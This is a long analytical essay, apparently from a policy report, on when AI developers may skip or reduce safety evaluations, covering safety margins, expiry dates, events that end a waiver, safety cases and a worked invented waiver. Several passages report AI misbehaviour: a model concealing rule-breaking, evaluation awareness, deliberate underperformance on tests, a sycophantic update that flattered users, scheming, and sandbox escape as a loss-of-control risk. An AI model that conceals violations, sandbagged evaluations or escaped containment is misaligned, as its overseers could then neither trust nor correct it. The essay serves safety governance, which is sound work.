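The knowledge test doesn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, which complied with requests several times as often. o1 scored much higher on that test than Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the compliance test doesn't distinguish those two. The compliance figures are rough, since even a model that refused all 39 requests might comply with up to 7% of similar ones.

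Bowen and colleagues discuss the opposing view that a developer can stop testing once it has shown convincingly either that a model lacks a dangerous ability or that the model reliably refuses to use it. They reply that both results help developers and governments plan. For instance, weak refusals may be harmless today but could be dangerous in a later model with more knowledge. That is a good reason for a company to run both tests, but it doesn't show that a particular release would be unsafe with only one.

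The opposing view can justify less testing of a model's refusals, but not skipping tests of its abilities. If a model can't help with a chemical weapon even without safeguards, little harm follows when it fails to refuse on that subject, so the developer has a fair case for testing those refusals less. If the evidence shows only that the model refuses, its abilities still matter, because attackers may jailbreak it, retrain it through a fine-tuning service or steal its weights. A developer that skipped the ability test also wouldn't know how much protection against theft the weights needed.

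Even the sound direction covers only misuse. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal doesn't address models that might act against their developers' intentions. Such a model could do harm with skills useful for ordinary work, such as programming, so a developer usually can't show that it lacks them.

### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity instead of its answers, could help where conduct is hardest to judge. When early versions of Mythos Preview broke rules and hid it, Anthropic found internal activity associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous. Its analysis of Mythos 5 also indicated that the model registered some of its reckless actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This matters for predicting future conduct because better instructions may help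 a model that deletes files by mistake, but may not help one that already recognises it is breaking a rule.

Methods for detecting evaluation awareness are not yet reliable enough to support a waiver. Two of Anthropic's methods agreed only weakly. In one training task, one method found signs that the model was considering how it would be graded in about a tenth of the text, while another found none. Anthropic suspects that the second method was too limited to detect them. A reviewer who had seen only the second result would have wrongly concluded that the model was not considering its grading, so a negative result is weak evidence until someone has measured how often the method misses such signs.

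A developer could estimate that miss rate by training known faults into copies of the model and counting how many the tool finds. Suppose it finds 90% of them and never raises a false alarm. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that the model had a hidden harmful tendency, a clean result would reduce it to about 0.1%. That is still five times the 1 in 5,000 at which skipping the $1 million test in the earlier example became worthwhile. The remaining risk could also be higher, because faults that researchers plant may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

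## Setting the margin, the expiry date and the events that end a waiver

A developer with good grounds for a waiver can soon lose them if it retrains the model or someone outside the company finds a better way to use the model. Whoever grants the waiver therefore has to decide how much margin for error to leave, when the waiver expires, and which events end it sooner.

### What the margin has to cover

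A safety margin is the distance between the level that a developer has measured or argued for and the level that would be unacceptable. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must include one whenever they judge whether a risk is acceptable. According to Samwald and colleagues, the margin has to allow for capabilities that testers failed to bring out, gains in capability after the assessment, and safeguards that people get round or switch off. The Code sets no figure, so each signatory chooses a margin that suits the risk and details it in its report to the AI Office.

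The drafters also mention the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer can start by checking how far each of its past models rose above its evaluation score once outsiders had worked with it for a few months. If the largest rise was 8 points, there is some evidence for an allowance of 8 points. A developer with only four or five past models should probably add more.

Safeguards need separate treatment. A filter doesn't change what the model can do, so the developer can't express its failure in benchmark points. The developer can instead check whether its argument would still hold without the most important safeguard. If it wouldn't, the waiver depends on that safeguard and has to end when the safeguard fails.

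### Gains without retraining

Later gains in capability are the hardest part of the margin to estimate, because many come from people outside the developer. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use tools, prompting it better, or generating many answers and picking the best. They compared the techniques by converting each improvement into training compute, much as Anthropic did for effective compute. A technique that raises a score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 5.

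Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. For example, researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts and arithmetic, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Fine-tuning added about 0.1% to Toolformer's training compute. Prompting a model to reason step by step brought a gain above 9 on many benchmarks without any training, although each answer then took about ten times as much compute to produce.

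Davidson and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning costs less than 1% of the original training cost in most cases, and less than 0.01% in some. They cite an estimate that the compute for GPT-4's training cost about $50 million. At that price, 0.01% is $5,000, which far more people can afford.

These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in any single one. A calculator also helps with fewer tasks than extra training does. A developer shouldn't add margin for a technique that its testers have already used. Step-by-step reasoning was once a surprise, but any serious tester now uses it, so the measured score already includes its effect.

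More recent evidence suggests that such gains still matter. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a new way of combining many attempts at an answer, which brought Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Supporting software can also add a lot. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gives a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first system of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw.

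Some gains depend on material that the developer's testers never see, such as classified data on pathogens or a government's private list of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues admit that the size of these gains is hard to estimate. Developers can therefore hardly be confident that a margin covers them, and a waiver that matters to national security may need a test by people who hold the restricted material.

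One objection is that clever software can't do much for a weak model, so the underlying model still limits what the system can do. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the most striking demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They think simple additions help less as models improve, but complicated systems with many tools may help more. If so, a developer can't measure an allowance on an old model and apply it to a much stronger one.

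### Putting the margin into numbers

Suppose a company wants to skip a repeat of an expensive cyber evaluation. Its experts agree that a model scoring 60% on a certain 400-question test would worry them. Write *S* for the model's score and *D* for the worrying score. The waiver is acceptable only if

*S* + *e* + *u* + *g* < *D*

where *e* allows for chance in the test result, *u* for weak elicitation, and *g* for later gains. The model scores 40%. With 400 questions, the one-sided 95% allowance for chance is about 4 points. The company's past evaluations suggest 8 points for weak elicitation, and it allows 6 for later gains. The total is 58, so the waiver is acceptable with 2 points to spare. An update that raised the score to 43% would end it.

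The 6 points come from a conversion like one that Davidson and colleagues use. On one maths test, one model scored 52% and another with about 200 times more training compute scored 72%. If the score rises by the same amount each time compute grows by the same factor, a gain of *x* points is worth 200^(*x*/20) times the compute. By this formula, an 8-point gain is worth about 8 times the compute, and a fivefold gain in compute is worth about 6 points. The company would need to work out how quickly scores rise with compute for its own test and models.

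The assumption of a steady rise can be badly wrong. On another maths benchmark, the same kind of calculation gave a 1.2-million-fold gain from fine-tuning and majority voting, and Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that some of their estimates look implausibly high. A developer should use the conversion only within the range of scores for which it has results.

If the company sets its margin in effective compute, it has to multiply the allowances for weak elicitation and later gains. If weak elicitation could hide a factor of 3 and later gains could bring a factor of 5, the model has to be at least 15 times below the dangerous level. Anthropic's original sixfold buffer would not have been enough. A 15-fold margin would not cover a single new technique with a 20-fold gain on the tasks that matter, so a waiver also has to end when someone publishes such a technique.

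Adding the points assumes that everything goes wrong at once. If the errors were independent, the company could take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 11 points in the example instead of 18. But they probably aren't independent, because the methods that today's testers missed are often the ones that outsiders find later. This overlap also means that addition counts some of the improvement twice. For a severe risk, a margin that is too wide is better than one that is too narrow, because it results in an extra test.

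### Choosing an expiry date

The allowance for later gains also limits how long a waiver can last. If the allowance covers a factor of *K*, and outside techniques double a model's effective compute every *T* months, it lasts *T* × log₂*K* months. With a factor of 5, it lasts about 14 months if effective compute doubles every six months, and about 7 months if it doubles every three.

Those rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones well. Goemans and colleagues call for better measures of these gains and more work on forecasting them. They think forecasting is most promising for gains from extra computing time, where researchers have begun to find regular trends, and harder for gains from supporting software. Until better figures exist, a developer should assume the fastest rate it finds plausible. For its most capable models in the EU, the six-monthly update may set an earlier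 limit.

A waiver needs an expiry date even if the list of events that end it is thorough, because some of those events happen without the company noticing. A criminal group that builds better tools around a model is unlikely to publish them. The company should count the waiver period from the last full evaluation, not from the day it granted the waiver. Otherwise it could renew the waiver every five months and never test the model again.

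### Events that end a waiver early

Measure 7.6 of the Code gives examples of events that can undermine a company's reasons for accepting a risk, and so call for an updated report. They make a good starting list for any waiver:

- The developer trains the model further, gives it new tools, or lets it use more computing time per answer, and its capabilities, tendencies or affordances change materially.
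- People start to use the model in materially different ways or build it into different systems.
- A serious incident or a near miss occurs.
- Test methods improve materially, or new findings cast doubt on whether the old tests predict what happens outside the laboratory.
- A condition comes about that the company itself had named in advance.

The company has to work on the last item at the start, because its report must state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. If a waiver assumes that a model can't complete a network attack, for example, the company should state that one completed attack in anyone's test ends the waiver.

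Incidents involving a "similar model" also count. The Code's definition of that term includes the reference model and any model with similarly safe status. A competitor's model can also qualify if the developer has reason to assume that its capabilities, propensities and affordances are materially similar. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't.

Most of these items depend on whether a change is "material", which a developer often can't tell without a test. In METR's example framework, the company runs light, perhaps automated, tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each phase of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools or gives new teams access. METR does not present the framework as its own recommendation, but the schedule is sensible for a model under a waiver because the light tests show whether the model is still inside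 its margin.

### A retrained model under the same name

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised that this could raise safety concerns, including about mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a brief fault could reach many of them.

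The results of OpenAI's behavioural tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. Repeating the previous version's evaluation would therefore not have caught the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update anyway. After further training, a developer also needs to have people use the model freely and take their impressions seriously. The Code similarly requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour.

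Willison (2025) notes that ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, so a waiver for "GPT-4o" could have covered six different models. A waiver should name the exact version it covers and not apply to any other version unless someone extends it.

The same problem arises with capabilities. In 2026 AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. One checkpoint, a version saved during training, finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer one did so in 6 of 10.

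The newer checkpoint succeeded twice as often as the older one, but ten attempts with each are weak evidence that it is better. If both were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would give the newer one a lead at least this large about 18% of the time. The 95% range for the true success rate runs from 7% to 65% for the older checkpoint and from 26% to 88% for the newer one. AISI would have needed about 40 attempts with each to have a four-in-five chance of confirming a real rise from 30% to 60%.

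But a developer can't use this uncertainty to keep a waiver, because it has to show that the model has not become much more dangerous, and the same results are compatible with a rise of as much as 65 percentage points. Even a checkpoint that failed all ten attempts could have a true success rate of up to 26%. If the original waiver assumed that the model could not finish the attack at all, the older checkpoint's three successes had already ended it.

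### Changes that leave the weights alone

Developers watch a model's weights closely but may overlook the software that runs it. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three infrastructure faults that had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips, and could make the software drop the most likely next token. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

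None of these faults made Claude more dangerous, but a fault like this can make the evidence for a waiver unreliable. For example, a developer might test a new model while 16% of its answers are faulty. If every faulty answer were wrong, a model with a true score of 62% would score about 52% and look weaker than a predecessor with the same true score. The real effect would be smaller, since many faulty answers would still be right, but it could easily go undetected in a similarity argument with a tolerance of 3 points.

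Anthropic also runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and the faults showed up differently on each. The developer should therefore record the hardware and software it used for each test. It should also run a small fixed set of questions on the live service at regular intervals and compare the results with those from the version it evaluated.

Compressing the weights to save money is another change that is easy to overlook, because it alters almost every weight only slightly and usually makes the model only a little less capable. But a compressed model might keep most of its knowledge of chemistry and refuse dangerous questions less often, so the developer has to test both ability and refusals. Compression also makes each answer cheaper, which lets an attacker buy more attempts.

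A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before each conversation, can also change the model's behavior. OpenAI's planned remedies for sycophancy included new system prompts as well as new training. If rewriting a prompt can reduce sycophancy, a later rewrite can bring it back. Raising usage limits, extending memory and sending some requests to a different model also leave the original weights unchanged, but each can invalidate an assumption behind a waiver.

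### When a reference model loses its status

A waiver based on similarity to an older reference model can end if new evidence shows that the older model's risks are unacceptable. The Code then gives the company six months either to find another reference model or to complete the skipped parts of the assessment and give up the other exemptions.

How much of that time the company can use depends on why the reference model failed. If attackers found a way round a filter that only the old model had, the new model may be as safe as before, and six months is generous. If a better test revealed that the old model could help with a biological weapon, a new model that the company had called similar probably can too. The company then has grounds to doubt its reasons for accepting the new model's risks, so it must update its report within a reasonable time. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it has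 to restrict the model, withdraw it or add safeguards. The company has at most six months to replace the comparison, but that doesn't entitle it to leave a known danger in place in the meantime.

One reference model can also support many waivers. Suppose eight models rely on a reference that can no longer be used, and the company has no substitute. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate time for most evaluations. One team that spent 20 business days on each model would need 160, but there are only about 130 in six months. A company that uses the same reference for many waivers should therefore keep a second one ready and list every model that depends on each.

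### Changes approved in advance

Ending a waiver at every change would be wasteful if the developer makes the same kind of small change each month. To handle such changes in medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Its guidance for devices that use AI, finalized in December 2024, calls for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

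A company that sells software for spotting broken bones on X-rays might plan to retrain it every few months on images from more hospitals. Its plan would specify where the new images will come from, how the company will keep the test images separate, and what share of fractures each new version must find. It would also cover how the company will tell users about an update and monitor the results. The company can release a new version under the plan, without a new application, as long as the version meets the plan's criteria. It can't use the plan to make the software detect tumours, because that would be a new purpose.

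American medical device law guards against drift. Many manufacturers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan that the FDA accepted in advance, they must compare theirs with the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved. Comparing each AI model with the last one that had a full evaluation applies the same remedy.

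Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act contains a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use to choose between job applicants. A substantial modification to such a system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. But if the system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider had already determined at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The provider's technical documentation has to describe those changes, their effect on performance, and the technical measures that will keep the system compliant with the Act.

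Neither arrangement covers general-purpose models as such, and the Code's safety chapter has no equivalent rule. A deliberate material change still needs a new full assessment before release, even if the company planned it a year earlier. The company must describe in its report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later versions may differ. It therefore already writes part of a change plan, but this doesn't exempt it from any tests.

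A plan is harder to write for a general-purpose model. The X-ray software has one purpose, and doctors can establish the right answer for every test image, but nobody can list all the tasks on which the next version of a chatbot must be no more dangerous than the last. Training a model in one subject can also change how it behaves in others, as it did in the experiments with insecure code. The FDA's plans cover changes that the manufacturer makes, whereas much of the risk from a general-purpose model can come from software that other people build around it.

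A plan could still work for small, well-defined changes that don't materially affect the risk. For example, a developer might get advance approval to move a model to compressed weights, on condition that it reruns the same 800 cyber questions and 3,000 harmful requests. The upper bound on any rise in the cyber score, measured from the last full evaluation, would have to stay below 3 points, and the upper bound on any fall in refusals below 1 point. If the compressed model failed either test, the developer would keep using the old weights. A plan to "improve the model through further training" would be too vague to approve in advance.

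The table assumes the waiver was sound to begin with. "Inside the margin" always means the margin from the last full evaluation, not from the previous update.

| Change | Tests to rerun | Does the waiver survive? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New serving software or hardware | A small fixed set of capability and refusal questions on the live service | Yes, if the results match those of the evaluated version |
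| Compressed weights | Capability benchmarks, refusal tests and jailbreak tests, with a comparison at equal cost | Yes, if both ability and refusals stay inside the margin |
| New system prompt or filter | Behaviour and jailbreak tests | Yes for capability tests of the bare model; for safety tests, only after a rerun |
| Minor further training | Light benchmarks for each risk, refusal tests and open-ended use | Only if every result stays inside the margin |
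| Major further training or a much stronger checkpoint | The full evaluation | No |
| New tool or longer memory | Tests of the tasks that the tool or memory could help with | Only for risks that it doesn't materially affect |
| More computing time per answer | The hardest tasks, at the new limit | Only if the original tests already allowed that much |
| New users or uses | Tests based on the new ways in which harm could come about | Only for risks that the new use doesn't materially affect |
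| Serious incident or near miss | Tests of the ability or behaviour involved | No, until the developer shows that the cause doesn't affect this model |
| Better test method or a new outside technique | The affected tests, with the new method | No, for the risks that those tests cover |
| Reference model loses its status | A comparison with another reference model, or the skipped parts of the full assessment | For six months at most, and for less if the new model may share the fault |
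| Expiry date passes | The full evaluation | No |

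## Deciding on a waiver and writing it down

Margins and expiry dates are useful only if a waiver specifies exactly what they apply to. If a developer writes that its new model is "about as safe as the old one", nobody can tell which finding would prove that claim wrong. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the railways avoid this problem by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A waiver needs only a small safety case, because it only has to justify skipping certain tests of one model for a limited time.

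### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

Suppose a developer wants to skip a test of whether its model can help a novice interpret photographs of a failed experiment. The developer claims that the model can't interpret photographs. The evidence is the technical specification, which shows that the model accepts only text. The argument connecting them is that a model can't interpret an image it never receives. A defeater is a doubt that would undo this argument. One is that another model could describe the photographs to this one in words. The developer has to answer that doubt, perhaps by pointing out that its text tests already include written descriptions of failed experiments. If they don't, it should add some before it drops the photograph test.

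*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses the same four elements to argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It breaks that claim down into ways harm could occur, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, a technical person with no hacking expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. Testers can't try this on real infrastructure, so they use practice puzzles that involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string. The developer then has to show that the puzzles resemble real attacks, that the pass mark matches an apprentice's ability, and that the testers brought out everything the model could do.

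The template starts with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model unable to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. A developer that wants to reduce an evaluation can use the same reasoning to decide which tests to keep.

### Inability, control and trust

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) explains the main kinds of safety argument by asking why someone won't steal a diamond. An infant can't steal it (inability), a prisoner can't get to it (control), and an honest person won't take it (trustworthiness). In a fourth kind, deference, the owner relies on the word of a trusted head of security, which for AI would mean relying on the judgement of another AI system.

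Developers asking for a waiver can easily confuse inability with control. If a model's training left out virology, the developer can argue inability, and that argument applies wherever the model runs. If the developer relies on the product having no internet connection, it is arguing control, so the waiver has to list each restriction as a condition. A developer that cites a record of refusals is arguing trustworthiness.

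Clymer and colleagues require six things of an inability argument:

- Expert testers have listed the ways a model could cause the harm.
- They have designed substitute tasks that any model able to cause the harm could also do.
- The model fails those tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do them.
- The model will still fail as it learns or as people modify it during the period of use.
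- The testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as real attackers would be.

A waiver mostly concerns the fifth point, whether the model will keep failing. The developer carries over the other five from the old evaluation, along with any weaknesses in them.

Clymer and colleagues consider inability arguments practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models become more useful. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, the evaluations researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted around the start of 2025 that these arguments would fail within a year. He was roughly right about biology at Anthropic, whose models passed most of the quick tests by early 2026. Developers can still make the argument for small models,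 which are also the ones they most often want waivers for.

### When a design fact replaces a test result

A developer that relies on a design fact instead of a test score can keep most of the cyber template, but has to prove different things.

| Part of the case | With a test result | With a design fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ways harm could come about | A list of attackers, methods and targets | The same list, plus any new route that the design opens |
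| Link to the real danger | A model that fails the substitute tasks can't do the real one | The real task needs something that the design leaves out |
| Evidence | Scores and transcripts | Training records, data audits, specifications and access controls |
| Main doubts | Weak elicitation, or a model that underperforms on purpose | Incomplete records, or another way to the same ability |
| Effect of an update | The score may no longer apply | The fact may no longer be true |

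A model can't distort a design fact by underperforming. But to conclude from that fact that the model lacks an ability, the developer needs a sound explanation of why the ability requires what the design leaves out, and nobody has one for most abilities of large models.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think AI developers rely too much on tests just before release. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. This supports giving design more weight. But aircraft engineers know how a wing's shape produces lift. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. The aviation comparison therefore works for the parts of an AI product that engineers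 understand, such as its input formats and network access, but much less well for claims about what a model learned.

A similarity argument compares two models, so it doesn't need such an explanation. Lee and colleagues warn that developers often infer that a model is safe because it is "no worse than baseline" when nobody formally certified the baseline. The waiver should therefore include the evidence that the older model was acceptable.

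### Faults in published cases

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that a misaligned model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked one or the other. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found several faults in this argument that could just as easily occur in a waiver.

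The main claim was that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, but the argument covered only scheming, the covert pursuit of aims the developers did not intend. The argument also didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition (over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). If a waiver's claim is broader than its argument, the developer may skip tests for dangers that nobody considered.

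The reviewers also objected to the "one or the other" structure, because a model with poor awareness of its situation might learn what it needs from its instructions, memory or tools. They recommended that Google DeepMind show that the model lacked both abilities, so that the case would still hold if one half failed. The tests had mainly covered the model by itself, but the reviewers counted eleven parts in a realistic internal system, including memory, tools, monitors and the people who approve its work.

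Some evidence had no argument attached. Google DeepMind described its test tasks without fully explaining why failure on them would mean failure in real use. Feakins and colleagues find the same fault in the cyber template, where a claim about new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence of monitoring. A developer makes the same mistake if it attaches a model card to a waiver request without explaining what follows from it.

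Google DeepMind had identified many of the defeaters itself, including that its tests might be too narrow, that the model might have underperformed on purpose, and that later software might make the model more capable. The company still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate these risks or explain why they were acceptable. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use.

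The case also included something close to a waiver, because it extended to "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues call this limit informal because it was not tied to anything measurable. Time alone is a poor limit because, as they note, developers are trying to improve planning and awareness of context to make products more useful.

The reviewers' counterexample to the need for stealth is a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike, which disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. The disruption was accidental, so it counts against the broad headline claim more than the narrower one about scheming. It is also relevant to waivers, because an update that seems too small to test can still do enormous damage.

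The reviewers praise Google DeepMind for publishing the case and consider the case's faults typical of the field. They could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on a release or meant it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions.

### What the test is worth

By the earlier cost comparison, a test is worth running if the chance of a problem is greater than *C*/(*d* × *L*), where *C* is the cost of the test, *d* is the share of problems it catches, and *L* is the loss a problem would cause.

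Suppose a full evaluation costs $0.5 million and would catch 80% of problems, and an undetected problem costs $100 million. The evaluation is worth its cost if the chance of a problem exceeds 0.5/(0.8 × 100), which is 0.625%, or 1 in 160. If the loss is $10 billion, the threshold falls to 0.00625%, or 1 in 16,000.

These thresholds apply when the alternative to a full evaluation is no test at all. Suppose instead that a $50,000 spot check would catch half of the problems. The full evaluation would cost $450,000 more and catch another 30% of them, so the choice depends on whether catching that 30% is worth $450,000.

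| Loss from an undetected problem | Run no test | Run only the spot check | Run the full evaluation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | Chance below 0.1% | 0.1% to 1.5% | Above 1.5% |
| $10 billion | Chance below 0.001% | 0.001% to 0.015% | Above 0.015% |

The middle range is where a reduction makes more sense than either a complete waiver or a full evaluation.

The result depends heavily on which costs the company includes in *C*. If the full evaluation also delays a release and costs the company $2 million in sales, *C* rises to $2.5 million and the first threshold rises from 0.625% to about 3.1%. A company could justify almost any waiver by counting enough lost sales, so it should list lost sales separately.

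The loss *L* is an average over the possible outcomes of a missed problem, and most missed problems won't lead to the worst one. A company can lower *L* by restricting who uses the model, setting an early expiry date and being able to withdraw the model quickly. It can't withdraw a model once the weights are published, so a waiver for such a model needs a much stronger argument.

### When nobody can defend the probability

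Few developers could defend a claim that the chance of a problem is below 1 in 160, let alone 1 in 16,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows why, using a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts that all had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reviewer had to be 99.3% confident in each part. By the same arithmetic, getting below 1 in 160 would require the chance of error in each part to be below about 1 in 1,100, and getting below 1 in 16,000 would require about 1 in 112,000. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, and separate lines of argument for the same claim could make these levels easier to reach.

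Past waivers won't settle the matter either. By the 3/*n* rule, a company would need 480 waivers without a failure to show that fewer than 0.625% of them go wrong, and it would have to run the skipped tests to find out whether any had failed.

Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold in their cyber template because numbers would suggest more precision than the methods can deliver. That is reasonable for the final judgement, but it still helps to calculate how confident the developer would need to be, because people can often tell that they are nowhere near that confident.

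A practical method is to calculate the threshold first, then ask several experts separately for a range of probabilities with reasons. If all the ranges are below the threshold, the waiver is reasonable. If some are above it, a quick test is usually a better use of time than more argument. For the gravest harms, the threshold may be so low that no one could honestly claim the probability is below it. The developer should then run the test unless it would have nothing to measure, such as a test involving photographs for a text-only model, or unless strict limits on access reduce the expected loss enough.

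### A worked waiver

In this invented example, a company finished a full evaluation of its large model, Alder, on 1 March and wants to release a smaller model, Alder Mini, on 1 June. The company distilled Mini from Alder and then trained it further on programming tasks. Alder handles text, images and speech, but Mini handles only text and costs an eighth as much to run. Both can run code in a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. The company keeps the weights on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune either model.

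The company's policy requires a full evaluation of every new model unless an outside reviewer agrees to a waiver. The company asks to skip all four severe-risk evaluations, and the reviewer decides on each separately.

| Risk | Decision | Spot check | Result that ends the waiver | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | Granted: no photograph tests and no new trial with novices | 40 new laboratory problems, chosen by the reviewer | Mini solves 18 or more | Head of biological testing |
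| Cyber offence | Refused: full evaluation before release | None needed | Not applicable | Head of security testing |
| Loss of control | Reduced: no test of survival on the open internet, but a full audit of Mini's behaviour | Attempts to break out of the sandbox | One successful escape | Head of alignment testing |
| Manipulation | Reduced: no speech tests, and a text study on one topic instead of four | The smaller study, with Alder as the comparison | Mini persuades significantly more people than Alder | Head of misuse testing |

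Each owner can suspend Mini without asking the product team. All the waivers expire on 1 September, six months after Alder's evaluation, so they cover only three months of use.

The biology claim reads: "Until 1 September, version 1.0 of Alder Mini, on our own servers and for customers whose identity we have checked, gives a novice no materially greater help with a biological weapon than version 2.3 of Alder did in its March evaluation." The company argues that the help Alder gave novices in its trial was acceptable with a margin to spare, that Mini learned its biology from Alder and from filtered text, and that Mini opens no new route to harm. Its evidence includes the trial report, a list of all the training data, and both models' results on 800 biology questions, on which Alder scored 58% and Mini 49%.

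The reviewer raises four defeaters:

- The programming data might include biology. The company searches the data, finds some software for analysing genomes, and retrains Mini without it.
- Mini might have scored badly because the testers used tools built for Alder. The company repeats the test with tools adapted to Mini, using a version that it hasn't trained to refuse.
- Mini is cheaper, so an attacker could ask it many more questions. This would help most if the attacker could easily recognise a good answer, which a novice in a laboratory often can't. The reviewer accepts this only in part and asks for a limit on use.
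- Alder's own trial might have been wrong. Mini could then be no worse than Alder while both were too dangerous. The company can't rule this out, so any new doubt about the trial also ends Mini's waiver.

Alder solves 30% of similar laboratory problems. Mini fails the check if it solves 18 or more of the 40 problems, which would happen about 79% of the time if it could solve half of such problems and about 3% of the time if it were only as good as Alder. Mini solves 9, so the waiver can go ahead.

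Before the spot check, the experts put the chance that Mini was materially more helpful than Alder at 0.2% to 2%. If they were worried about an improvement of that size, the pass lowers the range to about 0.04% to 0.45%. The company estimates that a serious attack would cost $10 billion. Because only identified businesses can use Mini and the company can withdraw it within a day, the reviewer accepts an estimate of 1 in 100 for the chance that a missed problem would lead to such an attack before September. The expected loss from a missed problem is therefore $100 million. A novice trial that costs $0.5 million and catches 80% of problems would be worth its cost only if the chance of a problem were above 0.625%, which is higher than the whole range.

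That 1 in 100 is the weakest number in the file. If it were 1 in 10, the threshold would be 0.0625% and most of the experts' range would be above it, so the trial would have to go ahead. The decision therefore depends at least as much on who can use Mini as on how the company built it. Opening Mini to the public would end the waiver. Publishing its weights would also end it, because people could then make modified versions that, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out, might not have passed the evaluation.

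The reviewer refuses the cyber waiver because the company trained Mini on programming after distilling it. Mini scored slightly lower than Alder on cyber questions overall (54% against 57%) but higher on those about exploiting flaws (51% against 44%). Because Mini is cheaper than Alder and better at exploitation, the design argument supports more testing.

For loss of control, the company argues that Mini can't copy itself to another server because the sandbox has no internet connection. The reviewer accepts this for the product, provided the company's own engineers don't connect Mini to the internal network. Because the argument depends on the sandbox, the owner has to check the cyber results before release. If they show that Mini is good at escaping from closed environments, the company must run the skipped test. The company still does the full audit of Mini's behaviour, because Alder's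 good conduct is weak evidence of how a model with its own training run will behave.

The company has no quick benchmark for manipulation, so the reviewer can't drop the persuasion study. With about 280 people talking to each model, the study would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share who change their minds.

The record should include the evidence, the calculations, any dissent and the names of everyone who approved the waiver. If the company also sells Mini in the EU, it has to check each part of the waiver against the Code of Practice, which does not expressly allow companies to skip internal tests.

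### Who should decide, and who has to prove it

The developer knows most about its model and can decide fastest, but it pays for the evaluation, while other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If a company would pay only a tenth of a $100 million loss, its threshold for running the test would rise from 0.625% to 6.25%. Goemans and colleagues add that evaluators may be tempted to choose tasks the model does badly, and that developers have strong reasons not to withdraw a model once it is on sale.

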